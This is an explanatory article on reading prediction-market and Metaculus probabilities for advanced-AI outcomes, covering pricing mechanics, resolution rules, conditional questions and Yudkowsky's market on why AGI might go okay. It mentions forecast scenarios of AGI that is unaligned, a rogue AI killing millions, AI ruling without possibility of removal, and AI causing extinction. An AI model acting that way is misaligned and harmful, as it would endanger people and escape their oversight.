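# Interpreting prediction-market probabilities for outcomes of advanced AI

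## How forecasting platforms turn bets and forecasts into percentages

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. A contract's price rises and falls as traders change their minds, and the exchange displays it as a percentage. The practice is old. Bettors put down nearly $211 million before the 1916 US presidential election, according to *Investors are betting big on ‘prediction markets’ Kalshi and Polymarket* (Roberts, 2025). The theory came later, with Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices gather scattered, local knowledge better than a central planner can. In 2007, a group of scholars including Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman argued that prediction markets could improve public and private decisions. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus recounts that history in Asterisk (2026). Unlike a prediction market,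 Metaculus collects forecasts without any betting.

Both kinds of platform now host questions about advanced AI: whether humanity will survive artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work), whether the transition to it will go well, and what would explain a good result. The percentages shown range from about 1% to about 50%. Whether any of them can be read as the probability of the event depends first on how the platform calculated it.

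### A contract at 14 cents

The basic contract has two sides. A YES share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a NO share does the reverse. Suppose YES trades at 14 cents and a trader buys 100 shares for $14. If the event happens she collects $100, a gain of $86. If it does not, she loses her $14. Writing *p* for the probability she gives the event, her expected profit in dollars is

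86*p* − 14(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 14,

which is zero when *p* is 14%. If she thinks the chance is 20%, she expects to make $6. If she thinks it is 10%, she expects to lose $4 and should be on the other side, buying NO at 86 cents, where the same belief gives an expected profit of 4 cents a share.

At a price of 14%, anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that has a reason to buy YES, and anyone who thinks it is less likely has a reason to buy NO. The price settles where the two sides balance, which is the whole argument for reading it as a probability. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) cautiously says that a 40-cent contract "is meant to represent" a 40% chance.

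Fees and early sales complicate this calculation. Fees slightly raise the probability a buyer must assign to the event to expect to break even; Kalshi was charging around 1% on bets in 2025, according to Roberts. Customers of Kalshi and Polymarket bet against one another, not against a house, and can sell their shares whenever they find a buyer. Someone who buys at 14 cents and sells at 25 makes 11 cents a share whatever happens later. So in a market that will stay open for years, a trader can profit by guessing what other traders will think next month, without having a view on the event.

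### Two ways to set a price

Polymarket and Kalshi each use an order book, which is a list of standing offers. Bids are the prices at which people will buy, asks are the prices at which people will sell, and the spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask. A new market on Polymarket has no price until a bid for YES and a bid for NO add up to a dollar. If one trader bids 14 cents for YES and another bids 86 cents for NO, the platform uses their dollar to create one share of each and gives each trader the share they bid for.

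From then on, Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. If the best bid is 10 cents and the best ask is 18, the page shows 14%, although a buyer would pay 18 cents, a seller would receive 10, and perhaps nobody has ever traded at 14. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site instead displays the price of the last trade, even if that trade is old. Exchanges want narrow spreads partly for this reason. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, which took effect in 2024, required participating firms to keep quotes posted in designated contracts during set hours.

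An order book is of little use when nobody else is around. That is a common situation on Manifold, where any user can open a market on any subject and people bet with mana (Ṁ), a play currency that they cannot turn into cash. Manifold therefore adds an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and moves it as people trade. The formula works from a pool of YES and NO shares:

1. A trader who thinks the price too low pays in some mana to buy YES.
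2. The market maker converts the mana into equal numbers of YES and NO shares and adds them to the pool.
3. It then hands YES shares to the trader, as many as the formula allows.
4. The pool now holds fewer YES shares and more NO shares than before, so the next YES share costs more.

*Maniswap*, Manifold's account of the method, gives a toy example in which a single $1 bet moves the probability from 40% to 60% in a pool of five shares. In practice, Manifold first matches a trade with any standing offers from other users (limit orders), then uses the formula for whatever is left.

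The price in the toy pool moves so far because the pool is tiny. *Liquidity* is how much money it takes to move a price by a given amount, and people often confuse it with trading volume, which counts bets already made. Those bettors have their shares, and their trades don't reduce the next bet's effect on the price. A yes/no market that has seen Ṁ100,000 of trading can therefore still move sharply on one new bet, as Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade* explains.

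### Metaculus: forecasts without a market

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site "is not a prediction market". Users set a slider to the probability they believe instead of buying anything, and they can revise their forecast until the question closes. Metaculus scores them after the outcome is known.

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It chose this rule because it is *proper*, which means that forecasters score best on average by entering their real beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who believes an event is 80% likely. If she enters 80%, she can expect 28 points. If she enters 90%, she can expect 21, and at 99% she can expect minus 34, because the penalty for confident error is so steep. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains almost nothing if she is right and loses many points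 if she is wrong. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

The percentage on a Metaculus question page is the *community prediction*, a median of users' current forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. A forecast of 99% raises the median no more than a forecast of 70% would, provided both are above it, whereas a confident trader with enough money can keep buying until a market price moves. The median can also change when users join or leave. In an example from Metaculus, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. If the user at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, although no one has changed their mind.

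### The four platforms compared

| Platform | What users stake | Source of the displayed figure | Who takes part | Who resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Real money, in a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency | Order book | Mostly small bettors, with sports the largest topic | Holders of the UMA cryptocurrency, by vote |
| Kalshi | Real money | Order book | Sports bettors above all, with some institutions | Kalshi staff |
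| Manifold | Play money (mana) | Limit orders and an automated market maker | Hobbyists, who also write the questions | The market's creator; moderators can overrule |
| Metaculus | Reputation, plus cash prizes in some tournaments | Recency-weighted median | Volunteer forecasters, many with altruistic motives | Metaculus administrators |

The real-money platforms have grown enormously. According to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket went from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, during the football World Cup, and was still $47 billion in August. Sports made up most of it. Politics came to under 2% of the July total. (Volume figures for Polymarket deserve some suspicion, since Roberts reports that forensic firms have found "wash trading" there, in which one person takes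 both sides of a bet.)

Very little of this money is bet on AI. The Asterisk analysis, which covered both exchanges from January 2024 to early March 2026, found dozens of AI markets with a combined volume of $25 million, about a thousandth of what the two exchanges traded in March 2026 alone. Those bets were on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Long-range questions about the outcomes of AGI are mainly on Manifold and Metaculus, where nobody stands to win or lose much money.

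The platforms also attract different people. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed nearly 12,000 active accounts for six weeks in May and June. The median account placed 46 trades, and the average trade was worth $6.50. Pew drew its sample from people trading on ten busy events, so more casual users probably trade less. Kalshi does not publish comparable data. In an online survey of 2,000 Americans for Scripps News, 19% said they had bet on a prediction market. The figure was 26% for men and 12% for women, and it was highest among the youngest adults. Respondents opted in to the survey, so it may overstate how many people bet. Metaculus has thousands of forecasters and lists AI and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) among its main subjects. Its forecasters have thought about AI risk more than most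 people have. They may be better informed as a result, or they may share the same assumptions, and a median cannot remove an error that most of them make.

### Resolution

*Resolution* is the decision on which answer was right, after which the platform pays out bets or scores forecasts. Traders bet on that decision. It usually matches what happened, but the wording of the question can make it differ.

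*Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander's column on prediction markets at Astral Codex Ten, describes a disputed Polymarket question. Users staked over $100 million on whether President Zelensky of Ukraine, who had vowed not to wear a suit until the war ended, would wear one in a given month. He wore a jacket that might or might not have counted as a suit. News outlets at first avoided the word "suit" and later began to use it, and the voters who resolve Polymarket questions switched sides several times before settling on NO. The voters hold a cryptocurrency called UMA, and those who vote with the losing side forfeit a stake to the winners. This rewards them for predicting how others will vote, and the true answer is usually, though not always, the easiest one to converge on. Kalshi's staff resolve its questions, while Manifold lets the user who wrote a question resolve it and explicitly allows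 questions that depend on that user's own judgement.

Platforms have different rules for questions that no answer fits. On Manifold, only moderators and staff can cancel a market, which is called an *N/A resolution*. It returns everyone's mana and reclaims profits that traders had already taken. Metaculus doesn't score these questions. It calls them "ambiguous" if the facts are unclear and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question turned out to be faulty. When data is missing, Kalshi's rules have the exchange work out a fair split of the money between the two sides.

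When a market can be cancelled, its price reflects the chance of YES if the market isn't cancelled. Suppose traders give a question a 10% chance of ending in YES, a 40% chance of NO and a 50% chance of N/A, which cancels the market and refunds them. Only the YES and NO cases affect their profit, and YES makes up one fifth of those. They will therefore pay 20 cents for a YES share, and the page will show 20% even though they all put the chance of YES at 10%.

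### Several answers, and questions with an "if"

A *multiple-answer market* lists several possible answers on one page. On Manifold, the creator chooses whether the answers compete, with percentages that sum to 100%, or whether each is a separate yes/no question, so that several can come true. An answer's 10% therefore means different things under the two designs. Metaculus also groups related questions on a page, but it does not force their medians to sum to 100%, even when only one of the outcomes can happen.

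A *conditional question* counts only if some other event happens first. Metaculus builds these in pairs from a "parent" and a "child" question, for instance whether humanity survives to 2100 if AGI arrives by 2040, and whether it survives if AGI does not. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not come about and scores the other in the normal way. The product rule of probability connects conditional figures to ordinary ones:

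P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, and gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving if it does and a 95% chance if it does not. The chance that AGI arrives by 2040 *and* humanity survives is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. The overall chance of survival is (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.95), or 86%. The 80%, 48% and 86% figures all come from one consistent set of beliefs, and a headline writer could call any of them the "chance that humanity survives".

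### When the price is the crowd's probability

A forecaster or platform has good *calibration* if events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Metaculus claims this for its community prediction, and both Metaculus and Manifold publish their records. Checking calibration requires many resolved questions, and a good record on elections and inflation figures is only indirect evidence about a forecast of something that has never happened.

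More trading does not guarantee accuracy. The Asterisk analysis compared prices on Kalshi and Polymarket with what later happened. Among markets lasting 90 days or more, those with heavier trading were more accurate, but in shorter markets there was no statistically significant relationship between volume and accuracy. The author suspects that some busy markets attract poorly informed bettors, or a handful of people staking thousands of dollars each.

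Polymarket tells its users that a market's price is the crowd's probability, and sometimes that is about right. In January 2026, during protests in Iran, Polymarket traders put a 20% chance on Ayatollah Khamenei losing power before the end of the month. Several thousand people had $6 million in that market, and Alexander thought they had probably reached the best estimate available. Conditions favored an accurate price. The question was clear enough, apart from odd edge cases, for traders to agree on what they were betting on. Winners could expect to be paid and to be able to spend the money. The deadline was weeks away, so a bet did not tie up funds that could have earned a return elsewhere. There was also enough trading for someone to notice and correct a bad price. Alexander lists "Will AI be misaligned?" among the questions he would most like markets to answer, and he describes the questions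 on that list as long-horizon, conditional or hard to resolve.

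## What the questions about advanced AI ask, and the figures they show

"Will AI go badly?" is too vague to bet on. A question writer has to decide what counts as bad, by when, and whether the question still applies if AGI never arrives. Questions on Metaculus and Manifold differ widely on these points.

The strictest questions count only extinction, or something very close to it. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) asks Metaculus users about extinction from any cause. The only factor users have listed there as raising the odds is an AI smarter than humans with the goal of wiping them out. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) also asks about extinction, but within five years of AGI's arrival. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) allows for a few thousand survivors but requires that AI be the cause.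 On Manifold, *Markets by James Dillard* (Dillard) includes a market on whether AI will "wipe out humanity" this century.

Other questions have a lower threshold for disaster. Part of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) sets it at the death of 95% of humanity. A Manifold market covers "doom", which can include fates other than death, and one answer in Manifold's *What will be true about AGI and longevity in 2040?* requires only that AGI turn out "unfriendly/unaligned", whether or not it kills anyone. Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition* (2020) covers the good outcome instead.

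The table runs roughly from the worst outcome to the best.

| Question | Platform | Deadline | Forecasters or traders | Figure | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | Metaculus, jzima | 2100 | 1,700 | 1% | Undated |
| Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct? | Metaculus | Five years after AGI | 168 | 1% | October 2026 |
| Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals? | Metaculus, lbiii | 2100 | 76 | 2% | October 2025 |
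| Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100 | Manifold, Dillard | 2100 | 814 | 14% | June 2026 |
| If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the human population by 95% or more? | Metaculus | 2100 | 309 | 30% | September 2025 |
| Doom if AGI by 2040? | Manifold | 2040 for AGI | – | 45% | Undated |
| AGI is developed and turns out unfriendly/unaligned | Manifold | 2040 | 42 | 20% | May 2026 |
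| Will there be a positive transition to a world with AI radically smarter than humans? | Metaculus | 2300 | 415 | 50.8% | April 2025 |

Some of these figures have barely changed. The positive-transition question stood at 50% in January 2025, when Metaculus had 387 forecasts for it. Others have changed a lot relative to their size. The figure for extinction within five years of AGI fell from 2% in October 2025, when the question had 142 forecasters, to 1% a year later.

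### How much of the spread comes from the wording

Probabilities vary greatly with the severity of the outcome, even when the platform and deadline are the same. Metaculus forecasters give a 35% chance that the human population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If a global catastrophe occurs, they give a 25% chance that an AI failure will be the cause, according to a June 2026 figure from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*. Multiplying the two gives about 9% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The figure for a collapse to fewer than 5,000 people is 2%, less than a quarter of that.

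Metaculus also asks forecasters when the last human would die if AI caused extinction before 2300. The median answer is July 2046, and forecasters put three quarters of the probability before 2084. Extending the deadline of an extinction question from 2100 to 2300 should therefore raise its figure by no more than about a third.

For smaller disasters, the probability depends heavily on the deadline, at least in Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*. Its prices imply a 3% chance that a rogue AI will have killed at least a million people by 2030, 36% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Only eight people have traded in the market, so these levels deserve little weight. The rules are also narrower than the title suggests, because they require that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted its actions. A disaster that a company foresaw and ignored would not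 count.

*The curve of AI death*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for asking about a range of death tolls in this way. It proposes a power-law curve, in which each larger toll is less likely than the last, as with plagues. The approach is appealing partly because people could check the lower end of the curve against events. According to the post, markets on AI wiping out humanity "trade more like opinion polls".

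Making a question conditional on AGI's arrival raises the probability by excluding futures in which AGI arrives late or never. If AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by the deadline, the condition can multiply the probability by at most 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33. Dillard's 14% would rise to at most about 19%.

Differences in wording cannot easily explain the gap between Manifold's 14% and Metaculus's 2%. Both questions run to 2100, both require AI to be the cause, and neither depends on AGI arriving by a certain date. The Metaculus question should be slightly easier to satisfy, since it allows for a few thousand survivors, yet its figure is lower. The gap more likely comes from who takes part and how each platform combines their views into one number.

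### Why "not extinct" is not "went well"

A 1% chance of extinction within five years of AGI means a 99% chance that at least some people are still alive, not that the outcome is good. Metaculus forecasters evidently distinguish the two, since they put the chance of a positive transition at about 50%.

The remaining 49% can cover more than catastrophe. Besides extinction, it can include futures in which people survive under a permanent dictatorship or lose any say over their future. It may also include futures without radically smarter AI, because the question's title does not make it conditional on such AI arriving. If a hypothetical forecaster gives 10% to no such AI before 2300, 5% to extinction, and the headline figure of 51% to a positive transition, 34% is left for futures in which humanity survives and the AI arrives, but the transition is not positive.

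The size of that last group depends on what "positive" means, which people can reasonably disagree about. The middle half of forecasts on the question ranged from 22% to 70%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Manifold market on an okay outcome, by contrast, requires at least 20% of the best attainable value, so survival alone would fall far short.

Metaculus also has a set of questions about life after AGI. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) has forecasters assume, unless a question indicates otherwise, that AGI has not caused extinction. Under that assumption, they expect a biological human population of 8.79 billion five years after AGI, with a middle range of 8.4 to 9.28 billion. Because the forecast excludes extinction, it does not show that almost nobody thinks AGI will kill large numbers of people.

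The same set of questions shows how varied the surviving worlds might be. Metaculus forecasters expect annual world economic growth of 7.4% five years after AGI, with about 6.5% of people still in extreme poverty. They put the share of the US population in work at 40%, with a middle range of 18% to 56%. That share has been around 60% in recent years. Such a fall could mean leisure for everyone or destitution for many, depending on who owns the machines. (Each of these forecasts comes from a few dozen people at most.)

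### The clash between Metaculus's extinction question and the Ragnarök series

In 2023, Metaculus forecasts seemed inconsistent. The forecast for extinction before 2100 was 0.3%, while those on the Ragnarök questions implied a far larger chance that nearly everyone would die.

The Ragnarök series reaches its figure in steps. The creator of the series explains the definitions in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022). A catastrophe is a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years. Near extinction is a fall that starts this way and reaches at least 95% within 25 years. Forecasters first estimate the chance of a catastrophe, then the chance that a particular cause is responsible, then the chance that a catastrophe of that kind goes on to kill 95%. For AI, the chance of near extinction is

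P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(95% die, given an AI catastrophe).

By September 2023 this came to 3.39% for AI, up from 1.56% in June 2022. Adding nuclear war, engineered pathogens, nanotechnology and other risks brings the total to 3.66%, about twelve times the 0.3% on the extinction question. Those estimates were weighted by forecasters' track records. The ordinary community predictions implied 12.16%, about forty times the figure on the extinction question.

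These figures conflict less than they appear to, because if 95% of a population of eight billion died, 400 million people would be left. A 3.66% chance of near extinction is consistent with a 0.3% chance of extinction if the survivors have only an 8% chance of dying out too. On a closely related Metaculus question, 44 forecasters give a 22% chance that humans would go extinct within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million, if that happens by 2100. Combined with a 3.66% chance of near extinction, this implies about a 0.8% chance of extinction, which is still higher than 0.3% but much closer to it.

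More recent figures fit together better:

0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 2.6% for near extinction through AI

2.6% × 0.22 = 0.6% for extinction through AI

The second result is compatible with 1% for extinction from any cause. The first is close to lbiii's 2%, but one would expect a wider gap, because falling below 5,000 people is much more extreme than falling below 400 million.

This agreement is only modestly reliable because the inputs come from different months and different groups of forecasters, and one input has swung widely. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a 57% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people. Nine months later, it showed 30%. Using 57% instead of 30% would nearly double both results.

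Metaculus does not make forecasters keep their answers consistent across questions, and different questions often have different forecasters. Commenters on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* raise this as a reason not to read much into small differences between related questions. The extinction questions give another example of inconsistent answers. In October 2025, forecasters put the chance of extinction within five years of AGI at 2%. If that is right, and the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 is only 1%, then AGI has at most a 50% chance of arriving before 2095, yet Metaculus forecasters expect it around 2030.

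### Can 14% and 45% both be right?

Manifold's two best-known kinds of figure for AI disaster invite a similar check. Traders put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 14%, and the chance of doom if AGI arrives by 2040 at 45%. Assume for the moment that both markets mean the same event and that doom, if it comes, comes before 2100. Then

P(doom) ≥ P(AGI by 2040) × P(doom given AGI by 2040),

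so 14% ≥ P(AGI by 2040) × 45%, and the chance of AGI by 2040 can be at most 31%.

Even 31% is too high unless AGI arriving after 2040 carries no risk. If AI still had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity when AGI arrived after 2040 or never, the two prices would imply only an 11% chance of AGI by 2040.

Forecasts of AGI's arrival are much higher than that. In October 2026, Metaculus had a median date of November 2030 for the "first general AI system" and an upper quartile of October 2036, which implies a better than 75% chance by 2040. Traders in Manifold's longevity market gave a 24% chance that AGI would not be developed by 2040, or 76% that it would. If the chance of arrival is 75%, a 45% chance of doom given arrival would by itself imply a 34% chance of doom this century, more than double the price in Dillard's market.

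There are several ways in which definitions might close the gap.

The doom market might be about more powerful AI than the other forecasts are. Metaculus's question on *weakly* general AI has a median of September 2027 and uses tests such as a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *When will we have transformative AI?* (will_aldred and Matthew_Barnett, 2023) has a more demanding standard, and its median in February 2026 was May 2040, which means about a 50% chance by that date. Asked when most AI researchers will agree that superintelligent AGI exists, Manifold traders put over half of the probability on years up to 2040. Even these chances are well above 31%.

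**Doom after 2100.** The doom market's title sets a 2040 deadline for AGI but none for doom. In Metaculus's forecasts for the death of the last human, up to a quarter of AI extinctions occur after 2084. If a quarter of the risk fell after 2100, the 14% would correspond to about 19% with no deadline, and the ceiling on AGI by 2040 would rise from 31% to 41%, which is still too low to reconcile the figures.

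With AGI 75% likely by 2040, Dillard's market implies at most a 19% chance that such an AGI would wipe out humanity. The other 26 points of the doom market's 45% would have to come from outcomes that count as doom but leave people alive, such as rule by an AI that nobody can remove from power. A trader could coherently believe this, but then most of the 45% would not be for extinction, and anyone quoting it as the chance that AI kills everyone would be badly wrong.

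The longevity market casts some doubt on this last explanation. Its traders gave a 20% probability to AGI arriving and being unaligned, which implies about 26% if AGI arrives. That is much less than 45%, even though "unaligned" should cover nearly everything "doom" does, as well as many milder failures. However, only 42 people had traded in this market, and their prices were inconsistent. They gave 82% to AGI being used in longevity research without producing significant advances, which adds up to 106% with the 24% for no AGI, although the two outcomes cannot both happen.

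If the two events were the same, a trader could profit from the difference without having any view on AI. Suppose a market on AGI by 2040 stood at 75%. She could buy one YES share in the wipe-out market for 14 cents, one NO share in the doom market for 55 cents, and 0.45 of a NO share on AGI by 2040 for about 11 cents, which comes to 80 cents. If AGI arrives and doom follows, the wipe-out share pays a dollar. If AGI arrives without doom, the doom-market share pays a dollar. If neither AGI nor doom occurs, the doom market refunds her 55 cents and her AGI holding pays 45 cents. She gets at least a dollar on paper in every case.

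Few people will make this trade, because the guaranteed gain of about 25% might not arrive until 2100, which works out at 0.3% a year, and on Manifold it would be in play money. Contradictory prices can therefore persist for years, so the contradiction is not a sign that traders have found a subtle difference between the questions.

### When a company's announcement settles the bet

Several real-money markets on AGI resolve according to what a company announces. This makes the question precise and avoids arguments over whether a machine is really intelligent, but an announcement may be the wrong thing to measure.

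Polymarket's contract on OpenAI and AGI resolves to YES if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created AGI. Resolution relies mainly on information from OpenAI, but a consensus of credible reporting can also count, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. The price was 12% in June 2026, according to *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* by ClearMarket, which grades the rules of prediction markets. ClearMarket gave this contract a C, noting that the rules name several sources without specifying which takes precedence if they conflict.

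Kalshi has two similar markets. In April 2026, Solflare's listing *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* showed a 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. In June, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* showed a 71% chance that at least one company would announce it before 2030. Despite their titles, both markets would resolve NO if a company achieved AGI but didn't announce it, and could resolve YES if a company falsely claimed to have it.

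In September 2026 there were real claims of AGI to judge by these rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he believed the company had reached AGI with its new model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Zero Hedge's *OpenAI President Declares The "AGI Era" Has Officially Begun*, which credits Axios. A few days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that Astra had achieved AGI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

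Huang's post should not count on either exchange, because he does not represent OpenAI and was not announcing an achievement of his own company. Brockman's remark is much harder to classify. A company president is presumably an official representative, but it is unclear whether he was announcing something or giving his opinion. Kalshi's any-company rules require an official announcement that explicitly claims AGI, and they exclude phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI". Brockman did not use a phrase like those, but he did hedge by saying "I believe". Polymarket's contract evidently did not settle at once, since Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) was still discussing bettors' expectations for it on 7 September.

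A trader in such a market has to forecast how it will be resolved as well as what will happen. Suppose she thinks it 30% likely that an OpenAI executive will say something ambiguous about AGI, 40% likely that the people resolving the market would accept that statement, and impossible that OpenAI will make a plain announcement. She should pay 12 cents for YES. Another trader might pay the same because he thinks a plain announcement is 12% likely. An observer can't tell from the price which of these a trader believes, let alone whether OpenAI has AGI.

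Questions about doom have the same difficulty, and an agreed answer is less likely. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* uses a poll to try to avoid this. In 2100 its creator will ask experts, possibly including superintelligences, what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction or a fate worse than extinction before 2075. The displayed 38% is a forecast of the experts' answer if there are still experts to ask, not a probability of doom. When one of the 17 traders asked what would happen if the creator had died by then, the reply was that whoever was in charge of resolving the market should run the poll as he would have done.

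### What real-money exchanges list, and what keeps mass death off them

Most real-money AI markets are about companies and rankings. Kalshi's market on which company would have the best AI at the end of the year had more than $8.7 million in trading by mid-August 2026, according to Lance's *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Kalshi settles it with LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Claude, Anthropic's model, led at 66%. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,000 in trading. Polymarket also lists a question on whether the AI bubble will burst by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported that it stood at 6% in October.

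In June, Struct recorded 504 traders and $78,000 in volume for the contract on OpenAI announcing AGI. That volume was less than a hundredth of what Kalshi's leaderboard market had reached by August.

The U.S. Commodity Exchange Act, which governs Kalshi, lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission prohibit contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Extinction through AI is not on that list, but it might fall under one of the headings if the AI started a war or broke the law. The Act also lets the commission add similar activities by rule. An exchange that proposed such a contract would risk a dispute with its regulator over a market that few people might trade.

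The law is a weaker explanation for Polymarket, whose main site sends American customers to a separate exchange and has a whole category for Iran. Practical objections probably matter more there. Staff at both exchanges choose which markets to open, and a contract on human extinction by 2100 would look ghoulish and lock up customers' money for most of a century. If it resolved to YES, nobody would be alive to be paid. Manifold has fewer reasons to refuse such a market, because its users open markets themselves and bet in mana.

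## Why each route to a good outcome shows a low percentage

Traders in Manifold's best-known market about AI going well assume a good outcome and bet on what brought it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has argued for years that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, opened *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?* in 2023. He took the idea from Isaac King's Manifold market on why humanity survived and wrote new answers for it. When he announced his market on a forum, he called its topic arguably the most important of any prediction market so far. It closes in 2200. By 23 February 2026, it had 593 traders and about Ṁ370,000 in bets. New users get Ṁ1,000 for signing up.

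Yudkowsky wrote fifteen lettered answers. Most of them concern *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Two other answers have no letters. One covers anything not on the list, and the other is a joke.

| Answer | What brings about the okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|---|
| J | Something simple "just works", such as training a model on human data and then rewarding it for being kind | 17% |
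| C | Aligning systems like today's is easier than Yudkowsky predicts, and the leading developers manage it on the first critical try | 15% |
| M | AI systems do the alignment research | 13% |
| K | A new kind of AI overtakes deep learning and is much easier to align | 9% |
| I | Progress is gradual enough for people to learn safely from each stage | 8% |
| No letter | Something wonderful that none of the answers describes | 8% |
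| A | The world coordinates to prevent powerful AGI until people can enhance or upload their own minds | 7% |
| B | A tremendous effort delays AI and solves alignment first | 5% |
| O | Early AI makes civilization saner and better at coordinating | 5% |
| E | An AI that nobody could align happens to want a universe full of cheerful life | 3% |
| No letter | Reality is impressed by a long list of answers (the joke) | 3% |
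| L | Civilization collapses before AGI, and the next one is wiser | 2% |
| H | Competing AGIs keep one another in check, and humanity keeps a place among them | 1.3% |
| D | Early AGIs find that they can't align their own successors and work honestly with humans on the problem | 1.2% |
| F | Somebody has an amazingly clever idea that makes an otherwise unalignable AGI do good | 1.1% |
| G | Nothing can become so capable that it no longer needs human cooperation | About 1% or less |
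| N | A crash program makes some people intelligent enough to solve alignment | About 1% or less |

These prices come from a copy of the market page saved in March 2026, but they must date from between July and mid-September 2025. The copy includes a clarification dated 2 July 2025, so the prices can't be older than that. A trader count includes everyone who has ever bet in a market, so it should never fall, yet this copy shows 559 traders, fewer than the 578 on 14 September 2025 and the 593 in February 2026.

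### What the 17% is a share of

The answers compete, so their prices sum to 100% however likely or unlikely an okay outcome is. J's 17% means that, among the futures that turn out okay, traders expect J to be the reason in about one in six. To get the chance that AGI goes okay *and* J is the reason, a reader has to multiply by the chance of an okay outcome, using the product rule. With a 50% chance of an okay outcome, the result is 8.5%:

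0.50 × 17% = 8.5%

For a pessimist who gives an okay outcome 10%, and an optimist who gives it 90%, the same price leads to

0.10 × 17% = 1.7%

0.90 × 17% = 15.3%

All three can agree that 17% is the right price for J, so they would have no reason to trade with one another in this market, even though one of them thinks the good future is nine times as likely as another does. Yudkowsky could agree with every price in the table and be no more hopeful than he is now.

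The page doesn't include the missing number. Metaculus forecasters' 50.8% for a "positive transition" is a poor substitute, because multiplying it by 17% would combine two different definitions of a good future. Yudkowsky's standard is much stricter than most people's idea of "positive". He counts an outcome as okay only if it achieves at least 20% of the best attainable value and existing humans don't die or suffer some other awful fate. He measures the best attainable value by *coherent extrapolated volition*, his name for what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

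### Why an optimist would leave every answer low

Suppose a trader is 90% sure that AGI will go okay. She expects that AI will improve gradually, that training it to be kind will mostly work, and that AI systems will help researchers fix the remaining problems. Her view fits all of I, J, M and C. If she thinks each is equally likely to be chosen as the explanation and reserves 20% for everything else, she will price each of the four at 20%. Her low figures come from uncertainty about which explanation the market will settle on rather than from doubts about the future.

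J and C overlap especially heavily. If simple training makes an AI reliably kind, then aligning systems like today's was presumably easier than Yudkowsky predicted, so C looks true as well. Even a trader who is certain of J therefore has to guess which answer the market will resolve to. Yudkowsky noted beside O that it could be true along with other answers. At least one forum reader found it odd that only O had such a note, since he expected several of the leading answers to contribute to a good outcome.

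According to the market page of 8 June 2025, a trader also asked why the market made the answers compete, and someone replied by quoting the rule from King's original. Under that rule, the market resolves to the closest explanation, or to a mix if several reasons contributed significantly. If Yudkowsky's market follows the same rule, an answer's price is its expected share of the credit. Three answers could then each trade at 33% because everybody was certain that all three would be true and that the credit would be split equally.

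Some of the answers also combine several conditions. C requires alignment to be easier, safer and quicker than Yudkowsky predicts, and the leading group to finish before its rivals catch up. A requires worldwide coordination to succeed and to last long enough for people to develop some way of transcending their present limits. A treaty that delayed AGI for ten years while researchers solved alignment would look more like B. One forum commenter complained that the answer closest to what he expected usually also implied something he did not expect.

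The residual answer leaves less probability for all of these. Its share was 8% in the table's prices and 16% in February 2026. Yudkowsky warned that its meaning might change if he added answers, so a trader who buys it can't be sure which outcomes it will cover in ten years.

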